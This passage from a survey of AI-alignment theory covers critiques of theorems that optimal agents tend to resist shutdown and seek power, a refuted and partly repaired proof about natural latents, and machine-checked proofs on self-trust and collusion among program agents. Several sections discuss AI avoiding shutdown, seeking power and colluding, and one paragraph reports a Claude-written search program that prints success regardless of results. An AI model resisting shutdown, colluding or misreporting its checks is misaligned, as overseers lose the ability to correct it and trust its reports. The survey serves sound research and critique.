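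In the NeurIPS version of the work, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) described their symmetries as sufficient conditions. They warned that trained policies are rarely optimal and that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. They conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This claim is hard even to state in their model. Wentworth pointed out in a review of Turner's post, and Turner agreed, that the model's states have no internal parts, so it has no natural way to represent a resource or two agents competing for it.

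### Turner's later criticism

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the explanatory post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the agent in the model knows its reward function and chooses whatever maximizes it, whereas in actual reinforcement learning, rewards adjust a policy's parameters during training, and the trained policy need not be trying to obtain reward at all. Turner expected the post to damage the intuitions of readers who didn't already understand this.

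Turner objected that people took a theorem about optimal policies as evidence about trained ones, an inference that the 2021 paper had warned against. No reader had found a new counterexample. Turner preferred a 2022 follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli that does not require optimality. It concerns retargetable procedures, meaning those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting. If each setting that leads to a small group of outcomes has several rearrangements that lead to a larger group, most settings lead to the larger group.

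### The philosophers' assessments

In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to find that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards actions that leave it more choices later. This is not the same as a bias towards disempowering people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concluded that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires more substantial assumptions about what they want.

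David Thorstad had examined the formal results before the 2026 article, in a working paper titled *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in discussions of instrumental convergence: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would in fact pursue power, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values count against it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Turner and colleagues' theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown answers the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine, but it does not show that the machine would be dangerous.

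Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts options. Suppose an agent can choose among three ordinary endings or shut down. With independent random rewards, shutdown is best for a quarter of far-sighted agents. Now replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of 97 states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. For 97 percent of these agents, the best ending is in Dreamland, so they would enter it and stay. Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy safety measure. They could instead reply that an intelligent agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, which returns the share to a quarter, but this would concede that the number of states does not determine what agents want.

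The second answer is more plausible, and it makes the theorem depend on which differences between states are likely to matter for goals. A forum reader had made a similar point by adding a log of past actions to each state, which can turn the same environment into a tree in which every state has equal power. Turner agreed that this was possible and that instrumental convergence would then disappear. With such a description, goals can concern any detail of the agent's history. Most people expect real goals to be less strange, but that is an extra assumption.

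Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged values may have no bearing on how an agent behaves. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, the fact that the two numbers can be swapped does not show that this person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit a crime. The theorem counts rearrangements but does not measure how likely each one is, and Turner and colleagues' model does not represent the training that would make some likelier than others.

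### What concern the theorems support

Suppose developers have a 95 percent chance of giving a machine the values they intend, under which it accepts shutdown. Otherwise it gets a random rearrangement of those values. If there are four possible endings, one of them shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the one the machine prefers, a far-sighted machine would resist shutdown in three quarters of the failures, or 3.75 percent of all cases. The theorem helps establish the three-quarters figure, but the 5 percent failure rate and the assumption that failures resemble random rearrangements have to come from evidence about training.

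Even so, the theorem answers one objection to worrying about AI seeking power. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador had argued that artificial intelligence never evolved and so has no survival instinct that would lead it to dominate others. Turner and colleagues showed that an optimal planner needs no such instinct, because in environments with the right structure, staying switched on serves most of the goals it might have. Answering this objection does not establish that machines will be harmful.

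Turner also offered an analogy in the explanatory post. If typing random strings would usually make a computer explode, nobody would type a thesis on it just because a thesis is not random. They would first want to understand what makes it explode. The analogy supports caution when designers cannot explain well how intended goals differ from dangerous ones, but it weakens as they learn more about the goals that training produces.

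When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a reassuring sign that capable systems will follow badly specified goals less literally than simple ones do. But the exchange tested what a chatbot said about a hypothetical, and a system can explain a moral rule without acting on it. Thorstad's examples of training that went wrong, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, mostly come from simple systems, so they do not settle the matter either.

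In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended Turner's approach to trained agents. Their work addresses the gap between optimal and trained policies more directly than the 2021 theorem, but it still relies on assumptions about which goals are compatible with an agent's training. Anyone predicting that a particular system will avoid shutdown would first have to check those assumptions for that system.

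## A forum proof about natural latents refuted and partly repaired, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work together on how minds form concepts, posted a false theorem. Two readers refuted it about eight weeks later, which left a more important result that relied on it without a proof. The error here was mathematical, whereas critics of the power-seeking theorems had accepted the mathematics and disputed what it showed.

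### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

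Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Two separate samples of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so a thermometer in either one can measure it. Once the temperature is known, knowing how the molecules move in one sample does not help predict how they move in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, meaning it accounts for everything the observations have in common. If Alice's latent can be determined from either observation alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

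The conditions are also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that holds whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, an earlier post in the same programme, gives this as a reason to think that people can understand one another's words, and perhaps the internal variables of a neural network. The argument requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions and to divide the world into observations in the same way. Wentworth acknowledged in a forum discussion that the theorems can fail if Alice's and Bob's predictions agree only approximately.

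### Two definitions and a bounty

Real latents rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they miss. Let I(A;B|C) be the information that A gives about B when C is already known. A latent is a *stochastic* natural latent with error ε if

I(X₁;Λ|X₂) ≤ ε, I(X₂;Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε.

The first two are the redundancy errors and the third is the mediation error. A *deterministic* natural latent must meet a stricter redundancy condition. The uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either observation alone, H(Λ|X₁) or H(Λ|X₂), must be at most ε.

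The bias of a die shows the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Let X₁ be 500 rolls and X₂ another 500. Each set gives roughly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because 500 rolls can't determine its later decimal places. Rounding the bias removes those decimals, but rounding too much leaves the two sets of rolls dependent given the rounded number.

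When all the errors are zero, the existence of a stochastic natural latent implies the existence of a deterministic one. The possible pairs of observations fall into separate blocks, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. Any stochastic natural latent is this label plus irrelevant noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that when the errors are small, a stochastic natural latent still implies a deterministic one, with an error at most a modest multiple of the stochastic one's. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

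They then spent most of four months on the problem themselves. On 22 August they closed the bounty and announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". The proof relied on a theorem they had posted the day before.

### The resampling theorem

That theorem appeared in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* on 21 August 2025. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

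D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q),

which measures the cost of predicting with the distribution Q when the true distribution is P. The redundancy error I(X₁;Λ|X₂), for example, is the expected cost of predicting Λ from X₂ alone instead of from both observations.

Suppose both redundancy errors are at most ε, and every combination of values has a positive probability. Discard Λ and draw a replacement, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Since Λ′ depends only on X₂, X₁ adds no information about it once X₂ is known, and one redundancy error is now zero. The theorem stated that the other could not grow by much:

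I(X₂;Λ′|X₁) ≤ 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell proved it in three steps.

1. They diluted the latent. Let Γ equal Λ with probability *p* and otherwise be a blank that carries no information. This multiplies every error by *p* and leaves the ratios between errors unchanged. If any distribution broke the bound, a diluted version with errors as small as one likes would also break it. It should therefore be enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
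2. They replaced the KL divergence with 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is close to it when P and Q are nearly the same. The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots.
3. They went from P(Λ|X₂) to P(Λ|X₁,X₂), then to P(Λ|X₁), then to P(Λ′|X₁). On average, each move covers a distance of at most √(ε/2), so the whole journey covers at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

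### The flaw in the approximation

Jeremy Gillen commented soon afterwards that the first step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious, though the rest made sense to him. He and Alfred Harwood were starting a project with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, and had planned to try for the bounty. It had already closed, so they decided to work through the proof and improve its constant. They wrote in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it.

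The approximation in the second step is accurate only when P/Q is close to 1 for the outcomes that matter. Dilution multiplies P and Q by the same factor, so it shrinks their difference but doesn't change their ratio.

For example, let an outcome have probability 0.04*z* under P and 0.01*z* under Q, with the remaining probability on one other outcome. As *z* shrinks,

D(P‖Q) ≈ 0.04*z* · ln 4 − 0.03*z* ≈ 0.0255*z*,

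while the approximation gives 2(0.2√*z* − 0.1√*z*)² = 0.02*z*. At *z* = 1 the exact figures are 0.0259 and 0.0205, and at *z* = 0.01 they are 0.000255 and 0.000200. Both numbers fall about a hundredfold, but the divergence stays about 1.27 times the approximation. If P is 10,000 times Q instead of four times, it stays about 4.2 times the approximation, and larger ratios make the discrepancy as large as one likes.

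Gillen and Harwood had put the objection a little differently in their comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They wrote that a third-order term, which the proof had dropped as negligible, did not vanish as *z* shrank. The post's authors first replied that the term does vanish, because it is multiplied by P, and that the flaw was "not obviously" fatal. The term does vanish, but this doesn't save the proof, because the term shrinks in proportion to *z*, as do the terms the proof kept, and so never becomes negligible beside them. In their next update, the authors accepted the objection and identified the missing condition as Q/P ≈ 1.

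The geometry in the third step is sound. The KL divergence is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance, so small redundancy errors imply small distances, and the distances for the three moves can be added as Wentworth and Lorell did. But a small Hellinger distance doesn't imply a small KL divergence, so the argument doesn't bound the KL divergence in the theorem.

### A false theorem

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. With Lorell's help they strengthened it to a family of distributions in which the ratio grows without limit, so no larger constant could replace the 9.

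For example, a machine is on half the time, and X₁ is whether it is on. X₂ is whether its indicator light is lit, which matches X₁ except that one time in a million the light is lit while the machine is off. Λ is the result of a fair coin toss by the machine when it is on, and always tails when it is off.

Someone who knows whether the machine is on learns nothing more about Λ from the light, so one redundancy error is zero. Someone who sees only that the light is on would learn slightly more about Λ by checking the machine, because it might be off. The other redundancy error is therefore about 0.69 millionths.

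Λ′ is now drawn from the light alone, so that it is heads about half the time when the light is on. To someone who knows only that the machine is off, heads has a probability of about one in a million, but if the light is on, the probability is one half. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, and ln(500,000) is about 13. The new error is about 6.7 millionths, or 9.7 times the original. This multiple rises by about 5 each time the misleading light becomes a thousand times rarer. The theorem requires every combination of values to be possible, but the missing combinations can be given probabilities too small to affect these figures.

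### Counterexamples mistaken for computing errors

Both teams at first doubted the numerical counterexamples they found. Wentworth and Lorell had found cases with nearly all the probability on one outcome, similar to those Gillen and Harwood later reported, and attributed them to numerical error. When Gillen and Harwood found theirs, one of them was so sure of the proof that they spent a full day looking for a bug in their own code.

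The suspicion was reasonable, since ordinary computer arithmetic loses accuracy when probabilities are this small. Gillen and Harwood repeated the calculation in SymPy, a program that lets the user choose how many digits to compute, and the counterexample still held. They later discovered that SymPy sometimes dropped precision without warning, and switched to Mathematica.

The August post supported the theorem with a numerical search, in which the new error reached about four times the sum of the two original errors. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that their proof ruled out any ratio above 9/2. This was a separate mistake, because the distances in the third step allow a ratio of 5 when one original error is four times the other. They also reported that the new error never seemed to be much more than the sum of all three natural latent errors, including the mediation error. In one of the new counterexamples,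 it was 3.39 times that sum. Gillen and Harwood had listed this ratio as exceeding 9.77, and attempts to reproduce their figure failed until it became clear that it came from dividing by the largest error instead of the sum.

A search can miss counterexamples like these because they depend on extremely rare events. In the example with the light, the ratio is only about 4.7 if the light misleads one time in a thousand.

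### The authors' response

The authors posted updates as they checked the objection. After confirming the counterexample, they estimated an over 80 percent chance that it was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

They first considered measuring errors only by what a model predicts about the observations, not the latent. A commenter asked whether this would make the redundancy conditions trivial. It would, because replacing Λ with a variable drawn from X₁ doesn't change the distribution of the observations, so every latent would have zero redundancy error. The authors agreed that this form did not work. Another reader warned that the new measure could also hide large mediation errors.

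Their next conjecture, which they called chainability, was that applying several such replacements in turn adds up only a modest error. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. For the redundancy conditions, however, they obtained a proof after an evening's exchange with a language model, and one of them described this as a small positive update on how useful such models were. Let P be the original distribution, Q the result of redrawing Λ from X₁, S the result of redrawing it from X₂, and R the result of doing both in turn. Then

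D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof first establishes that D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). This holds because the forecasts of Λ in S and R depend only on X₂, and X₂ and Λ are related in the same way in P and S. By a standard inequality for sums of logarithms, D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q).

This theorem is true, but it doesn't restore the resampling theorem, because it measures the final distribution against the original latent rather than the replacement. In the example with the light, the original Λ is always tails when the machine is off, so heads, which is very improbable, never occurs and adds nothing to the error. With the replacement Λ′, heads occurs in half the cases where the light misleads.

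### A repair with a different measure

On 31 October 2025 Lorell posted a proof of the resampling result that uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence in place of KL. To calculate it, one takes the average M of two distributions U and V, and then averages their KL divergences from M:

JS(U‖V) = ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M).

M assigns each outcome at least half the probability that U or V assigns it, so the logarithms never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. This holds even when the light misleads, however improbable heads had seemed. The square root of the JS divergence also satisfies the triangle inequality, so Lorell could add distances directly, without dilution or an approximation.

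Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors from predicting Λ with X₁ alone and X₂ alone, and let ε_m be the mediation error, all measured with JS. If one redraws the latent from X₁, the first error becomes zero and the other two are at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)².

If all the original errors are ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same number as in the failed theorem. Lorell's version also covers mediation, which the August theorem did not. One lemma's statement names the wrong pair of distributions, but its proof uses the right pair and the argument holds.

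A reader who remembered the earlier counterexample had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs to search for a new one, and reported that the programs found none. The reader had not read the code. One of the programs ends by printing that all its examples verify the theorem, whatever the results were. The search adds little to the proof, which is short enough to check by hand.

The repair is partial because much of the surrounding theory uses KL. Wentworth told a reader that the proofs in *Natural Latents* rely heavily on KL errors adding up across independent variables, and that anyone switching to another measure would have to work around this. JS also penalizes errors on rare events less. Lorell left open whether to adopt JS throughout, and wanted a better reason for choosing a measure than making the proof work.

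### What depended on the failed theorem

The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* began by redrawing the latent so that it met one redundancy condition exactly. The next step was to improve the latent until no error could fall without another rising. The paper showed that, at that point, any two values of the latent compatible with the same observation imply the same distribution for the other observation. Merging such values leaves a latent that the observations determine.

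Without the resampling theorem, the first move could make the errors arbitrarily large. The authors had told a reader that the proof needed this move, because fully improved latents don't always have the property that allows merging. They had first noticed the property by assuming that one redundancy error was zero, an assumption they wrongly thought they had proved harmless. The conjecture therefore had no proof, but the counterexamples did not refute it. They showed that one way of constructing a better latent fails, and another might work.

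The refutation did not invalidate any theorems in the September 2025 paper *Natural Latents*. Its main result, whose proof does not use resampling, is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies the deterministic form of redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′, with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

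The failed result did affect the case for the paper's definitions. A version that Wentworth and Lorell circulated in March 2025 guaranteed only that one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. The September version gives a stronger guarantee, that they are a function of the other's, which requires the deterministic definition. In the introduction to the forum edition of *Natural Latents*, they wrote that their recent proof allowed this change "without sacrificing generality". That became an overclaim when the proof failed, and they added a note saying so. The theorems still held for deterministic latents, but nobody knew whether every good stochastic latent had a deterministic counterpart.

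### The conjecture after the refutation

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture. Harwood pointed out that two kinds of deterministic latent always exist. The first copies one of the observations, which leaves an error of H(X₁|X₂) or H(X₂|X₁). The second is a constant, which leaves an error of I(X₁;X₂), the information the observations share. Copying works well when the observations are nearly identical and a constant works well when they are nearly independent, so the harder cases are in between.

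Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that a stochastic latent could never do much better than the best of three options, which were copying the first observation, copying the second, or using a constant. A commenter on *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* showed that this does not hold in general. In the counterexample, each observation is a string of 200 random bits, with the first 100 the same in both strings and the rest independent. The shared 100 bits are a natural latent with no error, but each of the three options has an error of 100 bits.

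Their numerical results were more encouraging. For pairs of yes-or-no observations, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one's. For observations with three values, the highest ratio their searches found was about 1.79, though the optimizer often got stuck. In January 2026 they considered the conjecture probably true but had no good idea how to prove it.

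On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a proof, found with language models over about a month and checked by a proof assistant. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The conjecture is therefore a theorem, though with a much worse constant than the 9 that Lorell and Wentworth thought they had proved a year earlier. Readers later reduced the constant to 96. Another reader proved that it must be at least 1.948, higher than either ratio Gillen and Harwood had found by searching.

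Even a factor of 96 is too large for many uses. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is close to the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

One reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which switching to a deterministic latent could increase the redundancy error but not the mediation error. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another reader posted. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The original latent reveals X₁ one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It reduces the mediation error by 1 percent and has a tiny redundancy error. A constant latent doesn't reduce the mediation error at all, so the stronger theorem would exclude it, and every other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the original's redundancy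 error. Lorell's theorem uses the sum of all the errors, and by that measure the constant latent is less than 1 percent worse than the original.

### The bounty and the correction notices

Wentworth and Lorell had announced in August 2025 that they had solved the $500 problem themselves. They later crossed out the announcement on the bounty's page. A related offer, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, included an extra $500 for whoever claimed both prizes, and they had reduced the offer because the first prize was gone. In December 2025, the offer's opening note still said that they had claimed the first bounty.

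*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the post that states the false theorem, was slower to change. A June 2026 copy had no correction notice, and there was still none at the top of the post on 19 August, ten months after the refutation. The counterexample and the authors' updates were in the comments, so a reader who stopped at the end of the proof would not have seen them.

The post that relied on the theorem, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, also had no notice at the top in late June 2026, as a copy from that month shows. Later in August it had a notice that described the invalid step and linked to the new proof. The forum edition of *Natural Latents* had a correction from its authors, but in November 2026 the correction still described the conjecture as open, three months after Lorell had proved it.

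## Organized review and computer-checked proofs, 2015 to 2026

A proof assistant checked Lorell's 2026 proof about natural latents. MIRI had tried such software a decade earlier, on the problem of self-trust. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar used the proof assistant HOL4 to implement a method by which a program could approve its own replacement. MIRI reported that Fallenstein wrote code because researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the practical difficulties lay.

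### A logic with a copy of itself inside

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version if the update comes with a proof of its safety. Verifying the operating system requires a reflection principle, "if φ is provable, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, no consistent proof system of the kind used here can prove this principle about itself for every φ.

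They therefore worked with two copies of higher-order logic (HOL), the logic that HOL4 uses. Outer HOL is the logic the software runs, and inner HOL is a formal description of that logic written within outer HOL. The argument from a proof in inner HOL to a truth in outer HOL has two steps.

1. Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved this in HOL4.
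2. In one particular model, the symbols in φ mean the same as their counterparts in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds such a model for a given φ and proves that the meanings match.

So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds in outer HOL. The program produces this theorem even when φ is false, and the theorem then implies that inner HOL cannot prove φ.

The model in step 2 needs a universe of sets, and outer HOL cannot prove that one exists, because doing so would prove HOL's own consistency. So Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but HOL4 can check only what follows from it.

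Earlier work on inner HOL had used its own axioms for sets. Fallenstein and Kumar proved that the traditional assumption implies all of these axioms, to build confidence that they described set theory properly. Researchers can use a proof assistant to help guard against misformalization by linking a new definition to one that specialists already trust.

One inaccessible cardinal supports only one round of trust. Proofs in inner HOL cannot use the assumption that justified them, so the updated system could not approve the next update in the same way. The remedy, called model polymorphism, keeps count of the cardinals. Let LCA(*t*) say, roughly, that there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) say that version *v*, and any versions it leads to, behave safely for *t* updates. Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves that

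if inner HOL proves "for all *t*, LCA(*t*) → Safe(*t*, *v*)", then for all *t*, LCA(*t* + 1) → Safe(*t*, *v*).

Each round of trust requires one more cardinal, but it also uses up one update. The original system is safe for *t* + 1 updates if every version it would accept is safe for *t*. Since *t* is a variable, nobody has to fix the number of updates in advance, whereas the descending chain of theories in the dam example required this. The remaining assumption is LCA(*t*) for every *t*, which holds in some models of HOL if a still larger kind of cardinal, a Mahlo cardinal, exists.

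MIRI wrote that the coding had exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from polymorphism, the HOL feature that lets one definition apply to many types of object. The model has to keep all these versions apart. MIRI reported no error in the theory itself.

### The reviewer's warning and the unfinished agent

The external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper in Open Philanthropy's 2016 collection knew of no earlier system that supported such a deep tower of reflective reasoning in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start a similar project immediately. However, the work lacked two things that its motivating example needs. HOL4 contained a definition of a valid inner proof, but apparently no program within HOL that could check a given proof. Fallenstein and Kumar also had not built a self-updating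 program, so the method might still fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

Soares agreed, answering that putting an idea for reflection into code "helps vet the idea" and shows whether serious problems arise in implementation. MIRI wanted to encourage specialists in program verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, not to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

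The follow-on project was meant to produce a working example. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) listed a recommended grant of $36,750 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. By September 2016, Soares was calling progress "slow going" because HOL itself needed further development.

In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described the state of the project that January. Their agent was to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent had two parts. A suggester, which could be sophisticated and untrusted code, would propose a command with a proof that the command was no worse than a default. A simple verifier would check the proof and issue the default if the proof failed. Kumar and Fallenstein had formalized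 Botworld and designed the agent, but had completed only part of the proof that the design worked.

The reviewer had been right to worry about scale. The suggester's proof had to include a copy of Botworld, a utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. The running time of the 2015 software grew faster than the number of definitions, so the two had started on an alternative that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms. Finishing the agent looked possible but would take an estimated four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools.

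*Verified proof checking for higher-order logic* (Abrahamsson, 2020) supplied one of the missing pieces, a working proof checker for HOL with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Later work on Candle, a theorem prover that Kumar and Fallenstein had listed as unfinished, extended this guarantee down to the machine code. A self-updating agent would need a checker of this kind, though neither system is such an agent.

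### Löb's theorem in Agda

Löb's theorem, which underlies the obstacle, was easier to formalize than a way around the obstacle. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, gave three versions of the theorem in Agda, a proof assistant in which a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type. In Agda, a proof of "if X is provable, then X" is an interpreter, a program that takes the code of a proof and runs it. Löb's theorem implies that if it holds in a language where every program halts, that language cannot contain an interpreter for all of itself.

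Their shortest version takes 12 lines. It builds Löb's theorem into a tiny language as a basic rule and shows that the language is consistent if Agda is. This shows that adding Löb's theorem causes no contradiction in systems whose soundness one can explain rule by rule. They anticipated that readers might wrongly think the 12 lines prove nothing, or that they prove Löb's theorem for every system. The second version takes about a hundred lines and proves the theorem, assuming that the language has a quine, a program that can refer to its own source code. The third assumes only a way of quoting code. One could say of any of the three that a computer has checked Löb's theorem, although the first assumes the theorem as a rule.

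Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein also defined FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does. In the main text they proved only that DefectBot never cooperates and that CooperateBot always does. They left the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise, and gave a simple proof for a different formalization in an appendix.

Logicians had done related work before. Natarajan Shankar had verified Gödel's incompleteness theorem by 1986, Andrew Appel and colleagues used a form of Löb's theorem in Coq in 2007, and Robert Simmons and Bernardo Toninho formalized a provability logic in Agda in 2012. Others have since formalized standard provability logic in the proof assistant HOL Light. None of this work overturned an accepted theorem.

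In one forum thread, a beginner trying to formalize Löb's theorem in Agda declared □ in a way that made A and □A equivalent for every sentence A. Agda accepted the declaration, but a reader pointed out that it removed the difference between being true and being provable, so it did not describe provability.

A proof in a forum post about programs that play the game of chicken contained a similar mistake. One step went from "this program makes a certain move against itself" to "it is provable that the program makes that move", and a commenter showed that the resulting theorem was false. A proof assistant with the usual definition of provability would have rejected this step, but it could not reject the Agda declaration, because a definition can be logically valid without matching what its author meant.

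### Program cooperation in Lean

Computer-checked proofs are most developed for programs that read each other's code. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) formalizes in Lean the agents that Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, but sets no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs with limited proof searches and includes manually written proofs of how they play against one another.

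*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open in 2022. As conjectured earlier, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") defects against CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates. The question was difficult because swapping the two moves in the programs' code does not necessarily swap them inside the proof checker.

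Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system, S, in which it does. S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each move. Under one axiom, one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but the axiom doesn't specify which. A second copy of the axiom, with the constants swapped, ensures that swapping them in a proof never makes it longer. The argument is then short for any limit *k* on proof length.

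1. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof in S gives another proof in S, of the same length.
2. The exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. It therefore turns the sentence "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC" into "DUPOC defects against CUPOD".
3. DUPOC searches for a proof of the first sentence and CUPOD for a proof of the second, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would have found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and S proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

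This result, which Lean has checked, is about S, whereas Critch and colleagues worked with an unspecified extension of Peano arithmetic. If that extension's axioms said that "cooperate" is 1 and "defect" is 0, exchanging the constants would make those axioms false, and the argument would fail at step 1. Duclaux and colleagues state the restriction to S in the body of their paper but not in the abstract, where they say they resolve an open problem.

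As part of the project, Duclaux and colleagues also used Löb's theorem to refute Example 5.3(a) in the 2022 paper. The same kind of reasoning shows that the paper's answer about DIMCID and CooperateBot is wrong. Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, partly because three similar statements mean different things: that φ has no short proof, that "not φ" has a short proof, and that the system can prove that φ has no short proof. Lean distinguishes them because each has its own formula.

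Some outcomes depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. For these, the formal theorem makes the dependence explicit.

### A correct proof of a different claim

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It would have rejected Wentworth and Lorell's resampling argument. It would accept Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal, because it cannot check whether the definition of Pareto optimality matches what people expect of an optimal agent.

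*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, treats translating a statement from ordinary language into Lean as a separate task from proving it.

Assumptions need the same attention as definitions. A researcher could prove that an agent never loses a bet by assuming that its forecasts are always right. If two assumptions contradict each other, every statement follows from them, and Lean will accept the proofs.

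An overclaim can also rest on a theorem whose definitions and assumptions are all reasonable. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* describes a Lean-checked system of binding commitments meant to restore cooperation between AI agents that cannot read each other's code. The result assumes that every agent goes through the system, which a proof cannot guarantee for real agents.

Duclaux and colleagues conclude that limiting what AI agents know about one another matters for preventing collusion. In their experiments, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma represents collusion, and programs cooperated more when they had more information about their opponents. Checking the theorem about DUPOC in Lean provides no evidence that this kind of cooperation is a good model of collusion.

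### Organized human review

People still have to read the definitions, and several groups have tried to organize this. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began reviewing Alignment Forum posts in depth. They wanted to find out what a useful review contains and eventually to write guidelines for an official process. They reviewed an essay on what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and Demski's informal research agenda on learning norms. Neither depends on a theorem, so the reviews are little evidence of whether this method would catch mathematical errors.

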